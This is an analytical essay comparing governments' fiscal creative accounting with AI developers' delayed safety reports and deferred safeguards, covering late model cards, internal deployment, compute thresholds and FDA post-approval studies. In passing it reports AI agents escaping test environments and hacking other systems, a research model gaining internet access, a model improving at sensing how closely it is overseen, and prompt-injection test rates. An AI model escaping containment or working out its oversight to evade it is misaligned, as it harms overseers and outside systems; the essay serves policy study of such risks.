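Governments have more reason to hide borrowing just before an election, when cuts would do them the most political harm. Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014), in *It Isn't Just about Greece*, tested this on 14 EU countries from 1990 to 2007. They also scored each country's budget for transparency, using features such as medium-term estimates, updates during the year and independently audited accounts. Greece scored lowest, at 0.50 out of 1, and France and the United Kingdom scored highest, at 0.87.

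In countries with opaque budgets, the stock-flow adjustment rose as an election approached. At Greece's level of transparency, the adjustment was about 1% of GDP smaller for each additional year left in the government's term. At the level of Italy and Portugal, the effect was about half as large, or €6.9 billion for Italy in 2002. The effect shrank as transparency rose and eventually disappeared. Recessions, too, increased the adjustment only where budgets were opaque.

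Alt and colleagues then broke the residual down into its components. Two items accounted for nearly all of the electoral effect, although Eurostat published the breakdown for only six of the countries, which did not include Greece.

The larger item was the purchase of shares. Suppose a state-owned metro loses €100 million a year and the government borrows to cover the loss. If the government records the payment as a subsidy, the deficit and the debt both rise by €100 million, and the adjustment is zero. If it records the payment as a purchase of shares in the metro, the debt still rises by €100 million but the deficit doesn't change, because the state has supposedly acquired something of equal value, so the adjustment is €100 million. Recording a share purchase is legitimate when the government expects a market return, but few loss-making metros can offer one.

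Portugal did this on a large scale. In 2002, an election year, Eurostat questioned roughly €7.4 billion in payments that the government had made to seven public enterprises, including Metro Lisboa, and recorded as share purchases. The government refused to provide information. Eurostat's director general, Yves Franchet, wrote to the European commissioner for economic affairs that there was "legitimate ground for suspicion", because the companies received the money regularly to cover accumulated losses.

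The other item was goods that a government had received but not yet paid for. Under the EU's accrual rules, paying late shouldn't reduce reported spending, but failing to record the delivery does. Greek officials admitted in 2004 that their statistical service had received no information on military deliveries since 1997. The correction added €8.7 billion of spending to the accounts for 1997–2003. The largest correction was for 2000, another election year.

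At Portugal's level of transparency, the two items together gave a government about 0.6% of GDP for each year closer to an election, which is a fifth of the 3% allowance.

In the same study, the Pact's introduction was associated with a significantly larger overall adjustment only where budgets were roughly as transparent as Greece's, and the increase there was about 4% of GDP. Von Hagen and Wolff had found an effect among all governments pressed by the deficit limit. The two results are compatible if those governments tended to have opaque budgets, but the earlier finding may have been too general.

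Some of the effect attributed to transparency may come from other differences between countries. Each country has a single transparency score for the whole period, so the score could reflect any lasting difference between, say, France and Greece, such as a stronger audit office or a different political culture. Alt and colleagues argue that transparency changes slowly and that governments rarely reduce it to make hiding easier, since the reduction would itself be visible. Their argument makes it less likely that gimmicks cause opacity, but a third factor could still cause both.

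### How far to trust the residual

In *Stock-Flow Adjustments, Government's Integrated Balance Sheet and Fiscal Transparency*, Seiferling (2013) argued that full accounts can explain stock-flow adjustments, which economists had treated as mysterious. He collected balance-sheet data for 22 economies. Once he subtracted the assets each government had bought and changes in the value of its debts, little of the adjustments remained. Finland's average annual adjustment fell from 3.78% of GDP to 0.13%, and Norway's from 17.79% to 0.28%. The relationship between the adjustments and fiscal transparency also disappeared.

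This argument is convincing for Finland and Norway, which had been buying assets, but less convincing as a defense of Portugal. If a government records a subsidy as a share purchase, the subsidy appears on its balance sheet as an asset, so Seiferling's method would subtract it too. A small remainder shows that a government's books are consistent, but they can be consistent even if a metro's losses are recorded as an investment. Seiferling doesn't claim to have overturned the earlier findings, and suggests looking for the explanation in the asset purchases, where Alt and colleagues found most of theirs.

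The newest challenge comes from Alves, Mendes and Leal (2026). *Stock-Flow Adjustments and Fiscal Sustainability in the European Union* shows that a sign error in calculating the stock-flow adjustment puts the deficit back into it. The result then correlates strongly with the budget balance whatever governments do. In data for 27 countries from 1995 to 2024, the correlation was −0.77 under the faulty formula and −0.13 under the correct one.

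This problem doesn't invalidate von Hagen and Wolff's result, although Alves and colleagues present it as a problem for the whole literature on creative accounting. Von Hagen and Wolff used the correct formula. They also compared adjustments with deficits, and a deficit is a balance with its sign reversed, so their −0.53 corresponds to a positive correlation with the balance, whereas the faulty formula pushes that correlation in the negative direction. A subtler problem does affect their result, because any error in a recorded deficit enters the adjustment with the opposite sign, which by itself creates a negative correlation between the two. But such errors should have created a negative correlation before 1998 too, and von Hagen and Wolff found none in that period.

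Still, the corrected series doesn't support the claim of concealment either, because its correlation of −0.13 is weak and points slightly the other way. The series covers three decades of bank rescues and many governments that had no trouble meeting the limit, so it could easily hide an effect confined to governments near 3%. The safest reading is probably that the 1998–2003 pattern was real but shouldn't be expected in every period.

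Koen and van den Noord (2005) listed individual gimmicks instead of relying on the residual. Their OECD working paper, *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe*, found that governments were more likely to use gimmicks as deficit rules became more binding. According to Alt and colleagues, the list has 206 entries, about a quarter of them Greek, for 15 countries between 1993 and 2003. It leaves out any gimmick that nobody noticed, which is the opposite of the residual's weakness, and it also includes some legitimate one-off measures.

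The residual misses some devices too. France's 1997 pension deal brought in cash that reduced the deficit and the need to borrow by the same amount, so it left no residual. The direction of the residual also depends on the rule. *Fiscal Rules and Creative Accounting in the EU*, a conference paper covering 27 countries from 1991 to 2012, explains that a government trying to meet a deficit limit pushes the residual up, while one trying to meet a debt limit pushes it down.

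That paper's main finding may be the most relevant one for AI developers, who write their own safety frameworks. The paper considers whether governments respect fiscal rules they have chosen for themselves more than rules from Brussels, and finds that national rules were also associated with significant stock-flow adjustments. Writing a rule yourself doesn't seem to remove the temptation to only appear to meet it.

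The EU's fiscal rules have since come to rely on the stock-flow adjustment, although the EU has not settled what it means. Under the system adopted in 2024, each country's spending ceiling depends on a projection of its debt. According to Alves and colleagues, the European Commission sets the adjustment in those projections to zero after the first two years for every country except Finland, Greece and Luxembourg. The IMF's framework flags countries whose projected adjustments look implausibly favorable.

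These disputes are possible because governments publish both a deficit and a debt, and anyone can subtract one from the other. A system card has no equivalent of the debt figure, so an auditor looking for deferred safety work would first have to find a second number to compare with the reported one.

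## Which models and releases trigger the duty

For most AI models, the day outsiders first got access and the day the developer published a safety report are both public. The gap between these dates shows how late the report was, but only if people agree on what counts as a release. Suppose Halden puts its model online on 3 March as a "research preview" and publishes the report on 28 March, when it drops the word "preview". The report is 25 days late if the preview counts as a release, and on time if it doesn't.

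It is also unclear whether the duty applies when Halden upgrades the model, when only its own staff can use a model, or when it trains a model with slightly less computing power than the law's threshold.

### Preview labels and late reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 under the label "Experimental". *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) announced it as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. Software developers could use it in Google AI Studio and paying subscribers in the Gemini app, but Google did not publish a model card with it.

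In July 2023 Google promised the White House a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, thought the promise almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released without a report. According to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no card because the company considered the release "experimental". A spokesperson also told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming".

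Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was six pages long, and in it Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, suggested that Google either hadn't finished its safety testing or had a new policy of holding back results until the full release.

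The card's later version doesn't quite settle which it was. By 9 May, 45 days after the release, Google had added the results of its dangerous-capability tests. The model had not reached any of Google's capability thresholds, but in cybersecurity it had reached the "alert threshold", a warning level that Google sets below the capability threshold. Google was preparing to test more often and speed up its safeguards. It also wrote that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a threshold. It gave no dates for the tests of 2.5.

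Google may have run the dangerous-capability tests before 25 March and published the results late. Or it may have relied on the older model's results on release day and tested the new model afterwards, in which case it deferred part of the assessment as well as the publication. The spokesperson named two kinds of pre-release testing, "development" and "assurance" evaluations, which the card describes separately from the dangerous-capability tests. This is slight evidence for the second possibility, though the spokesperson may not have given a full list.

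The label had little to do with the model. A footnote in the May version of the card explains that the model Google had been calling "Preview" there was the one it had released as "Experimental" on 25 March. Google put off its detailed technical report until the whole 2.5 series was generally available. PauseAI notes that none of the reports Google published by June named the outside testers or stated whether any government had taken part. PauseAI considers this an explicit breach of the Seoul commitments, which ask companies to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all". That may be too strong, since Google had by then disclosed that it had used outside testers.

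OpenAI had done something similar seven weeks earlier. On 2 February 2025 it released Deep Research, a tool in ChatGPT that browses the web and writes long reports, to subscribers on its Pro plan. The tool ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released separately. In a note added to *Introducing deep research* (2025) a day later, the company said it had tested the model, rated it "Medium" risk and added new protections. It said it would publish a system card when it opened the tool to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. It did both on 25 February, 23 days after the first release.

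OpenAI's explanation amounts to a staged rollout. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that safety testing came before the Pro launch, and that the company used the interval for more human probing and automated tests of selected risks. OpenAI also tested whether hidden instructions on a web page could hijack the tool. In trials that included images, the worst of these attacks worked 18.5% of the time before the new protections and 2.6% afterwards. If those protections were the ones OpenAI had mentioned on 3 February, the first users had them too, and mainly lacked the evidence of how well they worked.

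The argument for waiting to report is still rather weak. Pro subscribers could already make up to 100 queries a month, and on 5 February, before the card came out, OpenAI extended the tool to those in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary from that month, treats the launch as strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. The extra testing of selected risks also took place while the first group was using the tool. That is fine if those risks grow with the number of users, as large-scale abuse does, but less so if one capable user could cause the harm alone.

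Labeling a release a preview should do less to help a developer avoid the duty under California's SB 53. Under that law, a frontier model counts as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A company could claim this exception for a free public preview, but the claim would be hard to support.

Developers have become prompt in publishing reports on their main models in 2026, at least where the dates are clear. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of the company's cards, gives the same date for that model's card. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking with a system card on 5 March, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026; "SOTA" is short for "state of the art"). SB 53 had been in force for about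 two months by then and may have helped. But Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, a November 2025 model, is dated 18 November, so the practice was probably changing before the law applied.

Google's list is weak evidence for much more than that, because it dates each card by its latest update. For example, it dates the Gemini 2.5 Pro card 27 June 2025, more than two months after the first version came out.

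### New versions and old tests

Mahajan and a co-author complained about a different version of the same OpenAI model, and Google had faced a similar complaint a few weeks earlier. In both disputes, the developer had published a report on something closely related to the product it was selling.

The Google case concerns Deep Think, a slower mode of Gemini 3 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers. In December 2025, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) gave its score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, as 45.1%. On 12 February 2026, Google released what its *Gemini 3 Deep Think* calls "a major upgrade", which scored 84.6%. Google AI Ultra subscribers and selected researchers and businesses got access immediately.

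Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), which was in force at the time, requires a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for the upgrade. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that additional safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

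A week later, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes the model as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the previous week's Deep Think results, and by the end of the month Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in February's Gemini Drop* (2026) listed Deep Think as part of the Gemini 3.1 release. Gallagher concludes that users appear to have had an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor.

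Google's reply may have been accurate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card, describes 3.1 Pro as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", so a spokesperson could say in good faith that the upgrade ran on the older model. But the framework's test was about performance, which can improve a great deal without a new base model. The 84.6% is more fairly compared with December's 45.1% than with the 31.1% Gallagher uses, which exaggerates the jump because it is Gemini 3 Pro's score without Deep Think. The score still nearly doubled from December, although on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, the rise was only from 41.0% to 48.4%.

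Version 3.0 also allowed Google to skip steps where Google judged that an earlier assessment was "still appropriate". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes developers' frameworks for sometimes lacking clear decision authority. In this case, it would have helped to know who at Google had decided that the old assessment still held, and on what evidence.

Google had probably finished most of the testing before those seven days but had not yet published the results. The 3.1 Pro card reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode", and Google could hardly have started and finished one in a week. The model reached no capability threshold, and it stayed below the alert thresholds in every area except cybersecurity, where its predecessor had already passed the alert threshold. But the card also reports that the model had become better at working out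 facts about its own situation, such as how closely anyone was overseeing it. It succeeded almost every time on three such challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, now requires a new assessment only if performance has risen materially and Google believes the rise could undermine its reasons for calling the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, the second condition was only an explanation of why the rule existed. Under the new wording, Google could accept that Deep Think had improved enormously and still decline to reassess it.

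Version 3.1 of Google's framework also closes a loophole by comparing each new model version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small improvements add up. Suppose Halden upgrades its model five times in a year and each upgrade makes it 8% better at some dangerous task. If Halden compares each version only with the previous one, it may never see a material change, even though the model ends up 47% better than the one it tested. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the change, welcomes the clearer account of when Google reassesses new model versions. That seems right, even if the rule has become easier to satisfy.

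OpenAI's case depends on whether a system that thinks for longer counts as a new model. The company released GPT-5.4 Thinking along with GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version, but the system card covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. Mahajan and a co-author found no published safety tests of GPT-5.4 Pro, although by OpenAI's own figures it beats the best Google and Anthropic models at finding information on the web and solving abstract puzzles. They noticed the problem by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the previous Pro version, GPT-5.2 Pro, instead of the ordinary one. GPT-5.2 Pro scored noticeably higher. They guess that for at least two months it was the best available system for some biology tasks with possible military or criminal uses, without a published safety test.

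A commenter objected that Pro is probably the ordinary model, which OpenAI runs several times on the same question before picking the best answer. The commenter argued that if the ordinary model is safe in anyone's hands, Pro must be safe too. Mahajan and the co-author largely accepted this description of how Pro works. They added a prominent correction to their post, which also acknowledges that Pro versions had lacked their own cards since at least o3-pro and that others had noticed this before them.

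However, repeated attempts can greatly increase the success rate. Suppose the ordinary model solves a hard task in 30% of attempts. If eight attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. A system that always recognized the successful attempt would reach that rate without any change to the model. Real attempts are not fully independent and real selection makes mistakes, so the actual rate would be between 30% and 94%.

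The objection still has force, because an outsider could also buy eight attempts from the ordinary model and choose among them. OpenAI's tests already cover Pro for practical purposes as long as they gave the ordinary model that many attempts and a good way of choosing. OpenAI seems to have seen the difficulty. The GPT-5 system card, quoted in the discussion under the post, explains that OpenAI also ran its biology tests on the Pro version, because extra computation can raise scores and the ordinary model was close to the "High" threshold. Nobody outside the company knows whether it did the same for GPT-5.4.

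Google's results suggest that extra thinking doesn't always make a model more dangerous. In its cybersecurity tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it once Google accounted for the extra computation, and even with a lot of computation the mode showed no sign of greater ability. This is a good reason to test the slow version instead of assuming it is more dangerous or equally safe. Mahajan and the co-author themselves think it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro poses a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests also cover it.

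| Release | First outside access | Published safety results | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025; dangerous capabilities by 9 May | 22 days; up to 45 days |
| Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | 19 February 2026, in the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 19 February 2026 | None |
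| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026 | 5 March 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | None found | Open |

Six releases are too few to show that the fiscal pattern holds here, with gaps moving from the main models to modes and versions once a law required prompt reports. These releases also came to notice partly because someone complained, and the Pro gap is older than the law.

### Models that stay inside the company

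A model can do harm before anyone outside the developer has access to it. Staff may use it to write the company's security software or to help build the next model, and it may do something nobody intended during testing. A duty that takes effect at release doesn't cover any of this unless there is a separate rule for internal use.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company had not released that model, so no system card was due. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review sets a deadline for safety work on internal use, which most of the other texts lack, but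 OpenAI set the rule for itself and can change it.

Google's framework only partly covers internal deployment. Version 3.1 requires the first full capability assessment before the first external deployment. Once a model reaches a threshold for misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, Google must judge the safeguards adequate for external deployment, but it does not have to do so for internal deployment. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, the rule also covers "high-risk" internal uses, and Google gives automating that research as one example. Version 3.0 covered "large scale" internal deployment instead. The new term is better in that it can cover dangerous work by a small team, but Google must decide which uses are high-risk.

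Google's stricter internal rule applies only after an assessment finds that a model has reached a threshold, but that assessment has a firm deadline only for outside release. Google does promise to manage risk "as appropriate" throughout development, and it checks for large changes in ability after each round of later training. These measures would probably catch a dangerous model in practice, but Google would have no fixed deadline for assessing a model it never released.

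In Europe, it is unsettled whether the law covers testing before a model's release. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and by mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. According to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026), some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such testing beyond the law's reach. But under the Commission's guidance, a model's lifecycle begins before it reaches the market.

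Both views could be partly right. If a company eventually sells a model, the Commission can argue that the company's duties extended back over the model's whole lifecycle. If the company never sells it, the case for the exemption is strongest, and on that reading the law would require the least for models that a company considers too dangerous to release. The Commission may soon have to take a position. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

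This gap may be growing. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the strongest of these can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

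Companies are following the commitments when they hold back a model that isn't safe enough to release, so this shouldn't count against them. It also isn't deferral in the ordinary sense, because no outside user is waiting for a missing safeguard. But the staff and systems that use the model are exposed to its remaining risks, and so are outsiders if it escapes or somebody steals it. The Seoul commitments apply here, since they cover developing a model as well as deploying it. There is no public account of whether the companies have kept them, because the internal-use summaries that go to California are confidential.

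### Models below the size limit

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is practical because a developer can work out early whether a model will exceed it, without waiting for safety tests. The threshold is based on the assumption that the most capable models are also the ones trained with the most computing power.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If so, SB 53's duties for frontier models, such as publishing a report at release, did not apply to those models.

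A developer cannot avoid the limit by splitting training into stages, because the law adds the original training run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. Suppose Halden uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original training run and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below the limit. If an upgrade in the autumn adds another 10²⁵, the total becomes 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the upgraded model is a frontier model although the original was not.

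The definition doesn't mention the computing power a developer uses to run a large model that produces training material for a smaller one. A small model trained on a large one's answers could therefore stay under the limit while gaining much of the large one's ability.

None of this suggests that Anthropic was avoiding the law. It disclosed the figure itself, and every developer has a strong commercial reason to train more efficiently. Kaplan says better methods have contributed more to recent gains than raw computing power has. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025), an earlier outside study, estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when California passed the law in September 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and less than 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. Because the law's limit is fixed, the models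 it was meant to catch would fall below it.

Falling below the limit has mainly legal consequences. Anthropic publishes system cards for its major models anyway, but California could not penalize it for leaving one out for a model below the limit. Outsiders also have trouble telling which models are covered, so if a developer released a model without a report, a journalist might not know whether the developer had broken the law. The transparency report that SB 53 requires need not state how much computing power a model took to train, and Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high.

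Lawmakers can lower the compute limit. The EU's AI Act sets its limit at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and presumes that models trained with more than that pose systemic risk. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the law's definitions need updating. A lower limit would catch more of the capable models, but it would also cover older and weaker ones, and efficiency gains of sixfold a year would offset a tenfold cut in about fifteen months.

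The alternative is to define the frontier by ability. If developers do this by ranking models, the definition keeps up with progress, unlike the 10²⁶ threshold, but it can exempt a model that is more capable than anything its developer was selling a year earlier. Kahn and Nolan reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because it was "not a frontier model". The company's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks and came out the same week with a report. Yet OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have held it back. OpenAI didn't plan to publish a report on GPT-4.1 later either, so outsiders couldn't tell whether its risks had reached that level.

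## Safeguards promised for after release

Halden released its model on 3 March with three safeguards missing and promised to add them "in the coming weeks". Suppose its managers intended to keep that promise. By mid-April the language filter is half finished, the engineers building it want to start on the next model, and the business customers who would have to pass identity checks are already paying. The company now has much less reason to finish the work, even if everyone there cares about safety as much as before.

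### What changes on release day

Before a release, unfinished safety work holds up revenue. If Halden expects to earn $5 million a week from the model and the three safeguards would cost $3 million to finish, one week's delay costs it more than the work does. After the release, the $5 million arrives every week whether or not anyone finishes the safeguards. Halden then has a financial reason to keep its promise only if

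C < q × P

Here C is the cost of the remaining work, q is the chance that somebody notices the missed promise and acts on it, and P is what Halden would then lose in fines, customers and reputation.

Suppose getting caught would cost Halden a $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation, and $5 million in lost business, so P is $6 million. If q is 30%, the expected penalty is $1.8 million, and Halden saves $1.2 million on average by leaving the work undone. Even if a court fined it separately for each safeguard, the expected penalty would rise only to $2.4 million. Better detection would help more, because even with a single fine, Halden would finish the work if the chance of getting caught were above 50%.

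Companies also do safety work because they want to. If Halden would pay $1.5 million to have the safeguards even if nobody checked, the remaining cost is $1.5 million, less than the expected penalty, so it keeps the promise. Developers are therefore most likely to keep their promises after a release when they want the safeguards anyway, such as a filter that prevents embarrassing headlines. They are less likely to keep promises about identity checks, which drive away customers who may have built products around their existing access.

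Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in 1977 in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The best plan to announce may not be the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it does best to announce that it will never build flood defenses there. But once the houses exist, protecting them is the better choice, and people who foresee this will build there anyway. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by following a fixed rule than by choosing the best action at each moment.

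Halden's position is similar, except that the government in the example is trying to help the public at both dates, while Halden's later choice saves Halden money and leaves other people with the risk. Customers and regulators who understand this incentive should discount any promise of later safeguards, even a sincere one. A developer that intends to keep its promise therefore benefits from a way to bind itself to it.

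Halden has some reason to protect its reputation, because it will release other models, and if it misses this promise, people may not believe its next promise. P is therefore larger for a company with several releases a year, but only if somebody keeps track of what each developer promised and when it was due.

### Anthropic's promise to define its next safety level

Anthropic (2023) made one of the clearest early promises to do safety work later. Its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate without human help.

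Anthropic had not yet worked out ASL-4, and it promised to do so "by the time we reach ASL-3". Under the policy, it would define the ASL-4 abilities and their early-warning tests before it first trained an ASL-3 model. In announcing the policy, Anthropic made the same promise about the protective measures for ASL-4, which it had not yet written.

Anthropic had a good reason for this schedule. It wanted to always have rules in place for its next model without having to guess at every future level in 2023. Writing the rules one level ahead also lets the company write them before it has a valuable model that the rules would hold back.

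On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that had taken effect eight days earlier defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. For weapons, the threshold was substantial help to a moderately resourced state's weapons program. The policy did not contain the detailed early-warning tests, and apart from a note that security would have to stop theft by states, it left the ASL-4 protections to "a future update". The new deadline for describing those protections, a full level later than the old one, was before Anthropic trained or deployed a model that reached the ASL-4 threshold.

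When a journalist asked about this, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision that changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did define ability thresholds for ASL-4. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body.

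Anthropic had kept part of its promise and postponed the rest, under a policy revision it made seven months before the release. The revision was public but easy to miss. Anthropic's main list of changes did not include the removal of the original deadline, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from the same page showed it.

It would be a weak defense to say that Anthropic never reached ASL-3, on the grounds that it applied the protections as a precaution without establishing that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's own policy required it to treat a model as having crossed the threshold if it could not show otherwise, and the promise was meant to prepare for ASL-4. The delay probably did little harm in this case, since Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections and concluded that it did not.

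The ASL-3 protections, by contrast, were ready on time. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began preparing them while its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them. The policy would not have allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 as it did without those protections, but after the October 2024 revision, nothing had to wait for the ASL-4 text. The inequality predicts this pattern, but the ASL-4 work may also have slipped because it was harder. Anthropic had warned in 2023 that ASL-4 might depend on unsolved research problems.

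Under the original promise, Anthropic was supposed to stop training at the ASL-3 threshold until it had defined the ASL-4 tests. The company removed that requirement when it revised the policy, and it removed its promise to pause development in the rewrite of February 2026.

### Late frameworks and short promises

xAI missed a simpler deadline, the Seoul commitments' date of February 2025 for publishing a safety framework. According to Gallagher, xAI published a draft that month that consisted largely of placeholders, and followed it with a more complete version in August, six months late. Gallagher gives no explanation from xAI for the delay.

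Publishing a draft can be useful because outsiders can comment before the company settles its rules. But anyone who only counted published frameworks in February could have marked xAI as compliant. The delay also weakened xAI's Seoul promise to keep risks below its own thresholds, because there was little to exceed until xAI finished writing them. Its August version contained thresholds, including one for honesty.

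Two other promises from 2025 turned out better. OpenAI took about three weeks to publish the system card it had promised for Deep Research, and Google took about as long to add the missing test results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Both promises were to publish documents, which takes less work than most safeguards and is easy to check. OpenAI also had a reason to publish its card, because it had tied the card to a wider launch of the tool that it wanted to make. A promise to add a monitoring system is harder to check, because outsiders usually can't see whether the system is running or how well it works. The chance of detection, q, may therefore be lowest for the work that protects people most directly.

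### How often drug companies finish the studies they owe

A handful of AI promises is too small a sample to show how often developers keep them. Medicine has better records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often approves a drug on the condition that the company does further studies afterwards, so the company earns money from the drug before it has finished the studies.

On 30 September 2024, companies owed 1,636 required studies, and 30% of those were behind schedule, according to the FDA's latest *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*.

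| Reason for the study | Open studies | Behind schedule or abandoned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the drug in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Investigating a serious safety risk | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Confirming the benefit after an accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
| Confirming a drug approved on animal data | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,636 | 489 | 30% |

The other 70% were officially on schedule, but more than half of those studies, 616 of 1,147, had not begun, because their start dates had not yet passed. The FDA can also extend the deadline for a study in children and then treat the new date as the original one, so a study can be years later than the company first promised and still count as on schedule.

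The FDA does not publish the share of studies that companies finish on time. The closest official figures cover the 316 studies the FDA required in the 2018 financial year. Six years later, companies had fulfilled 35% of them and were late with 24%. The FDA had released companies from another 20%, for example because a study was no longer feasible or the drug had left the market. The rest were on schedule or awaiting review.

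*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) measures how often companies finished required studies in children by the original deadline. For new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023, 222 such studies were due by the end of 2024. Companies had finished 24% of them by the original deadline and 55% in total. More than half of the 222 had received extensions, which averaged 2.9 years.

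Companies seem less likely to finish more demanding studies. They had finished 71% of the studies of how a child's body handles a drug, which were planned to take about three years, but only 47% of those testing whether the drug works in children, which take about twice as long. The public data do not include the reasons for the delays, and some are surely legitimate. For example, it can be hard to recruit patients for a trial of a drug that is already on the market.

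Penalties may matter too. After an accelerated approval, which rests on early evidence, the company must report on its study every 180 days, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the company doesn't pursue the study diligently. These studies have a much better record than the ones in children, for which McGonigle and colleagues describe the FDA's enforcement tools as limited. But the studies involve different patients and drugs, so the threat of withdrawal may explain only part of the difference.

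Companies also agree to some studies that the law does not require, and they had fulfilled 69% of those dating from 2018, about twice the share for required studies. If penalties were all that mattered, companies would have fulfilled a smaller share of the voluntary studies. Companies probably agree most readily to studies that are short, cheap or useful to them, which could explain the difference.

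Keeping a public list can help over a long period. The FDA has reported every year on a backlog of studies that were open in September 2007. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows that by the end of 2024, 17 years later, only 28 of the 1,553 studies in the backlog of the FDA's main drug center were still open. Companies had fulfilled 1,119, and the FDA had released them from the other 406.

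An AI developer can build a filter in weeks and doesn't have to recruit patients, so its promises should be easier to keep than a drug company's. But drug companies owe their studies to a regulator that sets deadlines and publishes their progress, and most promises of later AI safeguards have no such oversight. The 24% figure is a reason to be cautious about these promises, but it would be a poor forecast of how many of them AI developers will keep.

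### When waiting is reasonable

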